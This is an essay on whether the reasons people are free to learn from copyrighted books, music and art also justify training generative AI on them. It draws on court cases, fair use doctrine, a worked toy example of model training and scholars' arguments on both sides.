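# Should the rules for human learning apply to AI training?

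## The argument that machines may learn as people do

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. Developers train it on enormous collections of existing works, such as novels, news articles, songs and photographs. Most of these works belong to somebody, and developers usually did not ask the authors before using them. By March 2026, there were 87 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States alone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright*. One of the developers' defences is as much moral as legal. People read books, learn from them and write their own, and no author may forbid this or charge for it. On this view, a machine should need no more permission than a reader does.

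Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights from the moment she writes it down or records it, including the rights to copy it, adapt it and distribute copies. Atkinson (2025) points out in *Unfair Learning* that this covers almost everything on the web. But copyright protects only expression, meaning the particular words, notes or images, and not facts, ideas or style. Anyone may write about a school for wizards, but not reprint J.K. Rowling's chapters.

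US law also excuses some unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market, and they favor transformative uses, which have a new purpose or character. They accepted Google's scanning of library books to build a searchable index as fair use. The philosopher Boyd (2024), in *When Is Fair Use “Fair” for AI (and When Is It “Use”)?*, describes a case in which the defense failed. The Internet Archive scanned books it owned and lent the files online, and the judge found that this was not transformative and would probably cause the authors a loss.

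### The argument in steps

Boyd's main interest is a newer defence, on which AI programs use what they find online in the same way that a person does. He reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. A person may read, watch and listen to a great deal online and draw on it, as knowledge or inspiration, when she makes something new.
2. She may make money from the result.
3. How much she takes in, and how fast, makes no moral or legal difference.
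4. An AI system can also read, watch and listen to a great deal and draw on it to make new things.
5. The only relevant differences between the two are quantity and speed.
6. So AI companies do nothing wrong when they build programs that use copyrighted works in this way.

According to the argument from human learning, developers may train models on works without permission because people may learn from them without permission. The argument depends most on premises 3 and 5. Premise 3, that quantity doesn't matter, looks obvious for people, but nobody has ever read a million books, so we may ignore quantity only because it has always been small. Premise 5 is also fragile, because a single further difference that matters would make it false.

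The argument also shifts from an AI system, which does the reading in premise 4, to a company, which gets the permission in the conclusion. With a human reader, the same person does the reading and gets the permission. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, offers a version that narrows this gap. In his version, people are free to read, analyse and build on whatever they can lawfully access, and they keep that freedom when they use AI to do it. He does not extend it to bypassing a paywall.

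Companies that sell music generators make the comparison most directly. When record labels sued Suno, the company replied that it had developed its capabilities as a human musician does, by studying genres, harmonies and timbres. Its competitor Udio likened its model to students who listen to music and study scores. Meta told the US Copyright Office that AI training resembles human learning, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng has said that AI should be as free as people are to read and learn from the open internet. Some who make the argument do not sell AI products. The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued in *Fair Learning* (2021) that copying by machine-learning systems should be fair because people, too, often copy expression when they want only the ideas in it. A working group at MIT (2026) compared an algorithm trained on scholarly articles with a researcher who reads many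 of them and draws connections.

The argument has also persuaded William Alsup, a federal judge in California. In June 2025, in a suit that authors had brought against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, he ruled that the training was fair use. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote. Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge of the same court, decided a similar suit against Meta and rejected the comparison. He said that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works. He still agreed that training is transformative, which is part of what developers use the comparison to argue.

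The U.S. Copyright Office also rejects the argument in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), because the law does not excuse everything people do to learn and because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect copies. *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*, from the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holder group, gives the second reason too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Atkinson quotes, object to the automation, the scale and the companies' market power.

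Authors have also used the comparison, with mixed results. In the Anthropic case, the authors' lawyer argued that authors could forbid the training of Claude because it was like training a person to read and write. Alsup used the same comparison to reject his argument. In the Meta case, a group of law professors argued that people learn from works all the time, but this has never been enough to make their copying fair use, so it should not be enough for a machine.

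### What training does

Training starts with copying. A company downloads web pages, scans books, or takes a collection that somebody else assembled. Software extracts the plain text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("illegal" might become "il" and "legal", in Atkinson's example). The software then gives each token a number, because the program being trained, a neural network, is a mathematical function that can take in only numbers.

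How the function responds depends on its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A modern model has billions of them. They begin as random values, so the output is gibberish at first. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The software feeds in the opening of a passage, and the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software compares those probabilities with the token the author wrote, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

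The Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". A toy model might choose the word after "There are few" from only "people", "sights" and "reasons", with one weight for each word, all set to 0. To get probabilities, it raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each weight and divides each result by their total, so each word starts with one chance in three. A common measure of the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right word, "people", which here is about 1.10.

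The adjustment gives the right word a target of 1 and the other two a target of 0, and moves each weight by half the gap between its target and its probability. The weight for "people" rises by half of 0.67, and each of the others falls by half of 0.33. This raises the probability of "people" to 45 per cent and lowers the error to 0.79. The next sentence, by Lemony Snicket and also among the Office's examples, begins "There are few sights", and the same rule moves the weights again.

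| | "people" | "sights" | "reasons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weights after Austen's sentence | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Probabilities | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Weights after Snicket's sentence | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Probabilities | 36% | 40% | 24% |

Nobody could read either sentence off the final weights, which hold a tendency that both authors contributed to. But ten passes over Austen's sentence alone would have raised the probability of "people" to about 86 per cent, and the toy model would then have finished her phrase correctly most of the time. The same training procedure produces both general patterns and recall of particular wording, and which dominates depends on the data and the model.

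The copies used for training and the trained model need to be judged separately. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making of an AI system into stages, from creative works through digital files, datasets and a trained model to the deployed service and its output. The files and datasets contain complete, exact copies of the works, which a company can keep as long as it likes. If the company deletes them, the model's weights remain. OpenAI compares a trained model to a person who has read a book and set it down. Critics answer that researchers have recovered some works from weights nearly word for word, an effect known as memorisation.

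The distinction mattered in the Anthropic case. Alsup excused the training, but not Anthropic's downloading of some seven million pirated books for a permanent library. The Leiden copyright scholar Smit (2026) explains in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* that the $1.5 billion settlement that followed mainly concerned the library. The argument from human learning is strongest for the weights, which at least resemble what a reader takes away. It is much weaker for the downloaded files, since a person who reads a novel does not end up with a second copy of it.

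### Two learners and 200 novels

Suppose a student wants to write novels, and a company wants to sell a program that writes them. Both start from the same 200 novels, all in copyright, and both buy their copies, so piracy is not an issue. The student already speaks English, so to keep the comparison fair, the company already has a general language model, previously trained only on licensed text and books out of copyright.

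The student needs a little under four years to read the 200 novels at one a week. She remembers some scenes vividly and a few sentences exactly. Most of the rest fades, but she gains a sense of how long a writer can hold back a secret in a chapter. Then she writes a novel. The company scans its books, about 20 million words if each novel runs to 100,000, and trains its model on them, perhaps within a day. It rents out the model, and a thousand customers can order a novel on the same evening.

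Few people think a student who learns from books by 200 authors owes them anything beyond the price of the books. If the argument from human learning is sound, a company that trains an AI on the same books owes them nothing more either.

### Words that decide the question early

Much of the argument's appeal comes from describing training with verbs normally used for people. Smit reads Alsup as reasoning that copyright does not restrict learning, that training is learning, and that copyright therefore does not restrict training. He objects that the second premise is a metaphor the judge took literally. Terms such as "neural network", "learn" and "memorise" come from talk about people, and few lawyers understand brains or networks well enough to notice where the comparison fails. Boyd similarly objects that "listening" and "studying" are things intelligent beings with moral status do, so applying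 the words to software needs an argument.

I don't think Smit's objection finishes the matter.

A metaphor can pick out a real likeness, and Smit grants in a note that a judge might find human learning and AI training similar enough for the law to treat alike, provided the judge gave reasons. "Learning" can also be defined to cover both. The philosopher James McIntyre, whose work Bozenhard (2026) discusses in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, takes learning to be the extraction of patterns from information. On that definition models learn, but so does the formula that a firm fits to its past advertising budgets and sales, which is the Copyright Office's introductory example of machine learning. Nobody supposes that the freedom to read was meant for formulas. If the word is wide enough to cover training, "learning is free" is no longer a truism about people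 and has to be defended.

The critics' terms can prejudge the question just as easily, since "theft" and "compression" each assume an answer. Lee and colleagues caution courts against metaphors that make hard problems look easy. It is safer to say that a company copies works, computes on the copies and keeps the resulting numbers.

### When a difference counts

An argument by analogy takes a rule that we accept in one case and extends it to another. No two cases are identical, so a difference between them counts against the argument only if it bears on the reason for the rule.

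Suppose a town lets residents gather fallen branches in its wood, and one of them arrives with a lorry and a crew. The lorry's colour doesn't matter, but whether its size matters depends on why the town gave permission. If the town expected households to take little and leave plenty for everyone, the permission doesn't cover the lorry. If it wanted the dead wood cleared before the fire season, the lorry is welcome, and a bigger one would be better.

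Critics of the argument from human learning need to do more than list differences between brains and chips. McIntyre doubts that anyone has clearly explained what the qualitative difference between human and machine learning is, or why it should matter morally, and a good objection has to answer him on both points. Advocates of "learnright", a proposed right of authors over machine training, at least address both. They claim that the old rule, under which copying needs permission and learning does not, depended on the limits of human learning, because no single person could absorb thousands of artists' work at once and produce variations on it. If they are right, the scale of machine learning matters because it removes the limits that the rule depended on.

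Smit reads Alsup as warning that if companies must pay to train models, then by the same logic schoolchildren must pay to learn to read. Atkinson applies the same test to defenders of AI training, arguing that if learning excuses a company that downloads every book it can find, it also excuses any person who does the same. Both arguments work only if there is no relevant difference between people and companies that train models. Bozenhard therefore sees the central challenge as finding a right that lets authors restrict training without restricting human learning.

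Four main differences might matter, and all of them appear in the example of the 200 novels. The company's model may retain passages that the student would forget. The company can also train on far more books than she could read (one Google model from 2022 trained on four million) and put far more work on the market. It owns its model and can copy, rent out or sell it, while nobody owns the student. Finally, the student is a person who carries her reading through her life, changes her mind about it, and can answer for what she borrowed, whereas critics say the model has no lasting self that could do any of this.

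## What people may and may not do when they learn from others' work

The student in the example bought her 200 novels before reading them, which kept piracy out of the question. The law expects roughly the same of a real student. In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, the law professor Brauneis (2024) reviewed the rules of US copyright that help or hinder human authors while they learn. He found many that ease the burden and none that removes it. Authors end up paying, directly or indirectly, for most of the copyrighted works they learn from. Defenders of AI training often write as if people could learn from whatever they like, by any means, for free.

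### What anyone may take

Nobody needs permission to read a book, hear a song or look at a painting, or to remember any of them afterwards. The owner's rights concern copies, adaptations, and public performances and displays, and a reader makes none of these. The facts, ideas and style in the work are also free to reuse. Brauneis gives the example of a journalist who learns to write short, sharp sentences from a Hemingway novel, then fills a news article with them. To win a case against her, Hemingway's estate would have to show both that she drew on the novel and that her article is substantially similar to it. She did draw on it, but the article isn't substantially similar, so she owes the estate nothing. Authors also learn a great deal from things copyright never covered, such as conversations or the shape of a leaf.

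A person who reads a pirated book does not infringe copyright by reading it, but whoever made or distributed the copy does. Brauneis warns against taking this to mean that the book is free. The rule determines whom the owner can sue and stops her from controlling each act of reading. If owners can stop most piracy, most people will read copies that somebody paid for. Someone who downloads a pirated file is in a worse legal position than someone who only reads one, because downloading makes a new copy.

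Even a learner who infringes copyright may keep the money she makes from what she learned. Brauneis imagines a young writer who makes an illegal copy of *For Whom the Bell Tolls* and, inspired by it, writes an acclaimed novel called *For Whom the Ringtone Rings*. Her book earns a million dollars, and schools assign it in place of Hemingway's, which loses $500,000 in sales. As long as her novel is not substantially similar to his, the owner of his copyright can recover no more than the profit on the one copy she should have bought. US courts can also award statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of loss, but Brauneis argues that these too should ignore the value of her new skills. By the same reasoning, a developer that pirated books would owe something for the books but no share of the model's earnings. This limits what an infringer owes but does not excuse the copying.

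### Copying in order to learn

Brauneis gives the example of wanting to keep Rachel Louise Snyder's novel *What We've Lost Is Nothing* at hand to study and reread for inspiration. (Snyder has sued both OpenAI and Meta.) He writes that he could not photocopy the library's entire copy and call it fair use, even if he truthfully swore that nothing he writes will ever resemble her book. He bought a second-hand copy instead.

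Teachers get more latitude, but not much more. Guidelines from 1976 let them hand out a complete poem of up to 250 words or an article of up to 2,500, if they decide to do so shortly before the class. Three academic publishers later sued Georgia State University for distributing excerpts from books to its students. After more than a decade of litigation, a federal court found that 37 of 48 excerpts were fair use. One chapter of *The Craft of Inquiry*, about 6 per cent of the book, was fair use, but two chapters of C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite*, 12.5 per cent, were not. The court also ruled against the use of 1.58 per cent of a handbook on qualitative research, largely because its publisher could show demand for licensed excerpts. The university never argued that it could copy a whole book.

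Companies have fared worse. In a 1995 decision that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, an appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers photocopied journal articles for their own use. The judges saw the photocopying as a system for multiplying copies without paying for them. Of these cases, Texaco's is the closest to AI training, because the copies were made for learning and a company stood to profit from it.

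One line of cases helps developers. Courts have excused copying when it was the only way to get at something copyright doesn't protect. In 1992 an appeals court let the games company Accolade copy Sega's code to find out what a game needed to run on Sega's console, even though Accolade then sold games that competed with Sega's. The AI music companies Suno and Udio rely on cases like this one to argue that no US court has ever ruled against a copy that the public never saw and that was used to make a non-infringing product.

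The Copyright Office replies that Accolade needed the functional parts of the code, whereas a company that trains a model on recordings to generate similar recordings wants more than functional elements. Even Lemley and Casey, who defend machine copying in *Fair Learning*, partly agree. They write that the fair use question should become "much tougher" when a developer trains a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande.

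### What learners pay

Daniel Jeffries, a defender of AI training, has said that *New York Times* journalists never paid Hemingway's heirs for what they learned from his terse prose. Brauneis thinks this is almost certainly false, because some must have bought a Hemingway novel, and part of the price went to the estate. American households own about 114 books each on average, some 14.3 billion in all, and in early 2024 99 per cent of households subscribed to at least one streaming service. Libraries and second-hand shops let people share the cost of a copy. In 2019 US public libraries held 1.77 billion items and lent them 2.98 billion times. Advertisers often pay for websites that are free to read, and otherwise the author has chosen to give the work away. Many countries let people copy books for private use, but buyers of copying equipment and blank media there pay a levy that goes to authors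 and copyright owners.

These figures show that most people learn from copies somebody paid for, but not that authors receive anything for the learning itself. A novel that passes through ten second-hand buyers can teach ten people for a single royalty, and a reader who forgets it pays the same as one who builds a career on it. A developer could therefore accept everything Brauneis says about payment and offer to buy one copy of each book, as the company in the example did. His survey is a strong argument against developers who paid nothing. The only objection it leaves against the company that bought its 200 novels is that the company had to scan them, while the student could learn from hers without copying a page.

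Some defenders of training argue that computers cannot read without copying, so courts should use the fair use doctrine to give machines the same freedom as readers. Brauneis doubts that training is equivalent to reading, because copyright's structure depends on human limits that training exceeds and because computers have no reaction to what they process. The copying is a technicality if he is wrong, but AI companies need another justification for it if he is right.

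Brauneis also defends the principle that learners should pay. He borrows an argument from the legal scholar Dawn Nunziato, who adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. Imagine an author who must choose the rules of copyright without knowing which generation she will belong to. She would not let authors copy everything freely in order to learn, because unless she belonged to the last generation, later authors would learn from her books without paying her. She would also reject unlimited copyright, because it would leave her too little material to learn from. Brauneis concedes in a note that few authors earn money from their work, and that the imagined author should not know whether she will be one of them. This weakens the argument a good deal. Somebody who expects to read far more than she sells might well prefer cheap access, and the thought experiment does not determine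 what the price should be.

### Copying from memory

Someone can pay for every work they learn from, make no copies while learning, and still infringe copyright in what they write later. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" (1970) was found to infringe "He's So Fine", a song by Ronald Mack that the Chiffons recorded in 1962 and that topped the American chart for five weeks. The older song repeats a three-note phrase (sol-mi-re) four times, then a five-note phrase (sol-la-do-la-do) four times. Harrison's song has the first phrase four times and the second three times, with a passage of about the same length in place of the fourth repetition. The harmonies are identical, and both songs add the same grace note in the same place. Neither phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert witness had never come across the two in that sequence anywhere else.

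In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Judge Owen (1976) questioned Harrison at length about how he had composed the song and concluded that he had not copied on purpose. Harrison had tried various combinations of notes until one pleased him. Owen thought it pleased him because his subconscious knew that it had already worked in a song he did not consciously remember. Owen ruled that this was still infringement, "no less so even though subconsciously accomplished".

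Harrison was free to hear "He's So Fine" and remember it for years. He became liable when he released what Owen called the very same song with different words, even though he had acted in good faith. He would have had a defence if he had never heard the original, because copyright allows two people to write the same tune independently. A developer that claims a musician's freedom to learn must also accept a musician's liability. If its model produces a protected melody from the training data, the developer cannot defend itself by saying that nobody intended this, and it can hardly claim that the model never encountered the song.

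### Whether the same excuse would cover everyone

The Copyright Office's first reason for rejecting the comparison with human learning is that fair use doesn't excuse all copying done to learn. A student could not copy all the books in the library for her own education and call it fair use. She would have to buy or borrow lawful copies, and the Office sees no reason to allow more copying because a computer does it. Its second reason is that people remember works imperfectly and filter them through their own personalities and views of the world, while AI training makes perfect copies and produces a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

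The first reason holds whatever turns out to be true of machines. The second, at least where it concerns copies, compares a person's memory with a company's files. A student's photocopy is as perfect as a scan on a server. Her memory is better compared with the trained model's weights, and for the second reason to hold, the Office would have to show that the weights contain more than an impression of the works.

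Atkinson develops the Office's first point by applying each of the four fair use factors to developers and then to people, as a test of consistency. Developers argue that their models turn old works into something new, but so does a person who reads novels and writes one. Developers say they are interested in patterns and ideas, and a person forgets far more of the wording than a model does. A person also needs to copy much less than developers, who copy whole works in enormous quantities, and this should count in her favour. Developers say that their outputs rarely compete unfairly with the originals, but a person's compete even less because she cannot write novels nearly as fast as a model.

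Atkinson concludes that whatever excuses the company excuses everyone. His shorter piece, *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, argues that society can exempt both people and AI from copyright, only people, or neither. He chooses neither, because exempting both would mean that nobody ever had to pay for a book again. His argument is aimed at for-profit companies that build general-purpose models. He sets non-profit research aside and does not claim that unlicensed training can never be fair use.

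Some scholars hold that training is fair because a model's output seldom contains anyone's protected expression. Brauneis argues that the same is true of most human authors' work, so a court that accepted this reasoning would have to excuse all copying for the sake of learning.

The obvious reply to Atkinson is that fair use depends on purpose. Someone who downloads *The Big Sleep* wants to read it, which is what Raymond Chandler wrote it for. A company that copies it along with millions of other texts may want a program that translates emails and corrects grammar. The Copyright Office objects to the comparison with human learning, but it thinks that training a general model on large and varied data will often be transformative. A court could therefore excuse the company and not the reader. Something similar has already happened with Google, which scanned whole libraries for its index without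 paying, while anyone who wants to read one of those books must buy or borrow it. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Brauneis quotes, has asked why a scholar may skim a million books by computer for free when one who reads a few closely has to pay full price. That is a good question about fairness, but the Google decision shows that Atkinson overstates how similar the two kinds of copying are in law.

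The reply is weaker when a person copies for the same purpose as the company. Suppose the student had pirated her 200 novels solely to learn how to write. She, too, would be using old books to produce new ones. A defender of the company might say that she also enjoyed the novels, and that enjoyment is what novelists sell. Brauneis objects that people cannot learn from a novel without responding to it, so a rule based on that response would disadvantage human authors for something they cannot help.

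The reply also conflicts with the argument from human learning, because it defends training as different from reading, and the argument depends on their being alike. A developer may well win a lawsuit by pointing to the difference, but it cannot then justify training by appealing to the freedom that readers have.

Purpose is also a matter of degree. The Copyright Office considers training most transformative when the model is for research or for a closed system, such as one that moderates online content. It considers training least transformative in cases like an image model trained further on a popular animated series to generate that series' characters. Between these is a model trained on recordings and sold to make new recordings, which is "at best, modestly transformative" because it appeals to the same listeners. If its owner used the same model to remove distortion from old recordings,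 the case for fair use would be stronger. By this measure, the company that trains on 200 novels to sell novels has little claim to a new purpose, and Atkinson's comparison with the student is strongest in that case.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training also looked at purpose. On 29 September 2026 it decided against Ross Intelligence, a defunct company that had trained a legal research system on 2,243 headnotes (short summaries of the points of law in a judgment) from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' rival service. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) interprets the decision as based on the system's purpose, which was to compete with Westlaw. But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports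 that the question was still unsettled for generative models in the federal courts two months after the ruling.

### Credit, plagiarism and tracing

People who learn from others are also expected to follow rules that courts don't enforce, such as the rule against plagiarism, which means passing off someone else's work as one's own. A student who hands in a Keats sonnet as her own has plagiarised, but she hasn't infringed copyright, because Keats's copyright has expired. A website that reprints a living poet's sonnet with full credit but without permission has probably infringed copyright, though it hasn't plagiarised.

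Copyright law lets anyone use another person's theory, but a scholar who uses it must also say whose it is. Novelists have no such duty to the writers who influenced them. So it matters which kind of human learner a developer compares a model to. The MIT working group chose a researcher, who must cite her sources. But a model's weights blend the contributions of many authors, as the toy model's weights blended Austen's with Snicket's, and do not record who contributed what.

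Fan artists, who draw characters from films, games and comics, object to tracing, which means directly copying another fan artist's picture without credit or consent. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) came across this taboo in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, for which they interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in 2024. About half took part in fan communities, and only one lived mainly from her art. They were recruited on Reddit and Twitter with a call for both positive and negative attitudes to generative AI, but the people who came forward leaned negative. Eight never used it, and the group's average rating of it was 2.13 on a scale from 1 (strong dislike) to 5 (strong liking). The researchers do not claim that the group represents queer artists or artists in general.

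One participant, a digital fan artist, compared training on art taken without consent to tracing, and training on art given with consent to drawing over a "base", a template that its maker publishes for others to use. An artist whose work is traced probably did not want it used that way. One remark is not evidence of how many fan artists share this view, but it is an example of how someone in the community applies its rule to AI.

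The remark is imperfect as a comparison with training. An artist who studies another's pictures for months and then draws in the same manner has not traced anything, and most of what an image model produces does not follow any one picture line for line. Fan artists also borrow studios' characters, often without asking, so their own practice does not require consent for every use. The remark is more persuasive about expectations. People who post drawings expect others to look at and learn from them, but few who posted before generative AI existed could have expected a company to train a commercial model on their work.

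Other participants cared about honesty as well as consent. One, who embroiders by hand, accepted machine embroidery as another way of making art, although it is often faster and cheaper. She said that people who use the machines don't try to pass the result off as handwork, and she did not think the same was true of AI. A company could address that complaint by labelling its model's output, without asking artists for permission.

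## Why people are free to learn, and whether those reasons cover machines

Whether the freedom to learn should extend to machines depends on why people have it. Some of the reasons concern what learning does for the learner, and these may not apply to a model. Others concern what everyone else gains when ideas move freely, and for these it may not matter whether the learner is a person or a machine.

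### Nobody can police a mind

The most obvious reason people are free to learn is that charging them would be impractical. An author would have to find out which readers had learned something from her book and how much of it they used later. Many readers couldn't tell her. George Harrison, for example, answered a judge's questions at length without knowing that he had drawn on the Chiffons' song.

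AI training is much easier to supervise than human learning. A company chooses the files it trains on, so an author or a regulator could in principle check whether a book was among them. Nobody can tell from the model's weights how much that book contributed, but enforcing a rule that required permission to train would take only the list of files. If people were free to learn merely because nobody could stop them, companies could not claim the same freedom.

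The difficulty of enforcement is also a poor explanation of why people are free to learn. Suppose e-readers could detect when a reader picks up a technique from a novel, and publishers charged her for it. Enforcement would be easy, but most people would still find the charge outrageous.

Lemley and Casey point out in *Fair Learning* that no statute guarantees a right to read. People could read, lend and resell printed books because none of this involved making a copy. Almost everything done on a computer involves making one, and companies that tried to create a market in second-hand digital music have lost in court. Lemley and Casey want the law to deliberately protect learning, so that readers don't lose the freedom to learn when they move from paper to screens.

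They also argue, on practical grounds, that a rule requiring permission would stop AI training or leave it to companies such as Google and Facebook that already hold plenty of data, and that authors would still not get paid. A training set may contain works by millions of owners, most photographs carry no information about who owns them, and US courts can award up to $150,000 per work infringed.

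That was in 2021. Large developers have since signed licences, but *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British government assessment that most reported licences are between large rights holders and large AI developers. An illustrator with a few hundred drawings scattered across the web is still expensive to find and hardly worth a contract. The company with 200 novels doesn't have that excuse, because it could ask for permission by writing 200 letters.

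### Freedom of thought

People need to be free to think, and nobody can think without using what she has read. James McIntyre, the philosopher who doubts that anyone has explained the moral difference between human and machine learning, considers an argument against training that starts from this freedom. As Bozenhard summarises McIntyre's article *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), it goes roughly like this:

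1. Suppose authors have rights like a patent holder's, which let them block uses of their work that copyright leaves open.
2. Learning from a work would then need the author's permission. But people have a right to freedom of thought, and in human learning this right typically outweighs the author's.
3. A model has no moral status, meaning that it does not matter morally for its own sake, so it has no right to freedom of thought.
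4. When a company trains a model, nothing outweighs the author's right, and the company needs her permission.

The student is exempt and the company isn't, because they differ in a way that bears directly on the reason for the rule. But McIntyre ends up sceptical about the first step because, according to Bozenhard, the nature of authorship makes him doubt that authors have such far-reaching rights.

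His doubt is well supported. Lemley and Casey note that a patent controls any use of an invention, while copyright covers only a short list of uses. Copyright also applies automatically, even to a doodle or an email. If it controlled every use, as a patent does, hardly anyone could write an email without risking infringement.

The second step also has a difficulty. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the furniture, because her right didn't disappear when something more urgent outweighed it. If freedom of thought only outweighs the rights of authors, the student who learned from 200 novels should owe 200 novelists something, but hardly anybody thinks she does. A simpler explanation is that novelists never had a right against people learning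 from them, and in that case a company can't violate it either.

McIntyre could answer that charging people for every borrowed thought would itself burden thinking, so this freedom must also cancel the debt. That seems right for anyone who accepts the first step, but it doesn't show that authors have the rights the first step gives them.

The employees' freedom of thought lets them think whatever they like about the 200 novels, but it does not cover the company's training, because the training does not take place in their heads.

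### Learning for whose benefit

Reading also changes the student, who finishes her four years with better judgement and perhaps a different idea of what she wants to write. Helping people develop in this way is one of the main reasons societies build schools and libraries, and it is hard to see how that reason could apply to a model. On the ordinary view, training makes a model more useful to others but does not benefit the model.

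Defenders of training often avoid this problem by saying that the freedom belongs to the people who build and use AI. Perault worries that publishers and lawmakers will restrict access to public information through contracts, technical barriers and broad readings of copyright, and that startups will suffer most. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, extends the argument to people who use AI to express themselves.

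Someone who asks a chatbot to explain how sonnets work is learning, but a reader's freedom to learn has never obliged anyone to give her reading material for free. Public libraries exist so that people can educate themselves, and they still buy their books. Licence fees might make the chatbot more expensive or worse, which would be a real loss to her, much like a rise in the price of books. That loss counts against a licensing rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would violate her freedom to learn.

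Developers have a better claim when they are doing research. Suppose a linguist uses a computer to count how often novelists wrote "shall" in each decade of the twentieth century. She is exercising her own freedom of inquiry with the computer as her tool, and it would be unreasonable to make her get permission from every novelist's heirs. A defender of AI training could describe it as the same activity on a much larger scale.

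The linguist, however, learns something. Training a model gives the company a machine that can hold back a secret in a chapter, but nobody there knows any better than before how long a writer can do so. Freedom of inquiry therefore protects the linguist better than it protects a business that sells novels, though a company that studies its model and publishes its findings is more like the linguist.

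EFF's other argument is about competition. It quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's warning that a handful of companies in control of training data could distort the market for generative AI. Its example is Ross Intelligence, which lost to Thomson Reuters. Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two firms that dominated legal research, and had first tried to get a licence.

Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, replies that AI companies already pay for engineers, chips and electricity without anyone saying that these payments threaten competition, and that only authors are told their price would harm the market. This is a good reply to a developer that simply doesn't want to pay, but a weaker one to Ross, because a chip maker will normally sell to anyone with money, whereas the owner of a rival product has a reason to refuse. Still, the remedy for a refusal need not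 be free use. Lemley and Casey suggest that the law might compel owners of some publicly important databases to license competitors on reasonable terms, as copyright already does in other areas.

### Letting ideas circulate

Another reason people are free to learn is that the public benefits. *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* (Bracha, 2024) traces this reason to the origins of modern copyright. In sixteenth-century England, the Stationers' Company, the guild that ran the book trade, held privileges meant to help the state censor books. The Statute of Anne of 1710 instead declared its aim to be the "encouragement of learning". But giving private owners control over books can also hinder learning, and people worried about this throughout the eighteenth century. The answer was that copyright controls only the making of copies. The English judge Willes said in 1769 that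 a man who reads an epic poem and learns from it to write epic poems of his own "is at liberty" to do so.

Under what Bracha calls the spillovers principle, everything in a work except its expression is free for the public to use, even when it is the most valuable part. The reasons are partly economic. One person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for the next person, so there is no need to ration ideas. Authors need enough control over copies to earn back the cost of writing, and any further control only keeps readers out and hinders later authors. The principle also rests partly on fairness. An author may deserve to earn more than her costs, but she can hardly take credit for all the good that other people do with her work.

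The principle covers skills as well as facts. Bracha observes that no writer sues a rival for learning to write from her books, even if the rival takes her readers, because the claim would be outlandish.

Of all the reasons, this one applies most easily to machines. If the aim is to get ideas into use, it shouldn't matter much whether a person or a machine learns them.

Lemley and Casey base their principle of "fair learning" on the same idea. Developers use photographs of stop signs to teach a self-driving car to recognise them, and the photographer's choices of light and angle are of no use for that. So they argue that courts should presume the purpose of copying is fair when it is to reach the parts of a work that copyright leaves free, even if the work is fiction and the developer copies all of it.

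Lemley and Casey would apply the same principle to people. They think Texaco should probably have won its case, because its scientists photocopied articles for the graphs and data, not the prose. They also think the news media should be able to show an amateur film of the Kennedy assassination, because viewers want to see what happened. Atkinson accuses defenders of AI training of excusing companies for what they would punish in people, but Lemley and Casey conclude that robots and humans should each be free to learn in the way that comes naturally to them.

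They have reservations about systems that learn from expression in order to produce more of it, such as MuseNet, an OpenAI music generator that could continue a Mozart piece in the style of a pop star. They say such training might still be fair, because people also learn music by singing other people's songs. But its output competes with the originals, and a program designed to write a new pop song in the style of Taylor Swift looks to them more like a substitute than a transformation. If the song is also too similar to one of hers, fair use is unlikely to protect it.

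This reservation applies to the company with the 200 novels. The company wants to learn how novelists pace a chapter and construct a sentence, not facts about stop signs, and it means to sell novels. The student wants the same thing, and Lemley and Casey would let her learn it without hesitation. Their hesitation about the company must therefore come from the copying or the competition. Competition in itself doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a person who learns from a novel is also free to compete with its author. How much the company's output adds to that competition is a separate question. That leaves the copying, which Bracha thinks should not count.

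### Copies that nobody will read

Bracha argues that a copy made only for training does not infringe copyright, so no fair use defense is needed, because copyright protects the value that people get from reading, hearing or seeing an author's expression. A copy that will never give anyone this value is just a physical object. He compares it with a book used as a doorstop, and imagines a spacecraft that lands on the dark side of the Moon and prints out a poem that nobody will see. Treating the printout as an infringement would be what he calls a physicalist fallacy.

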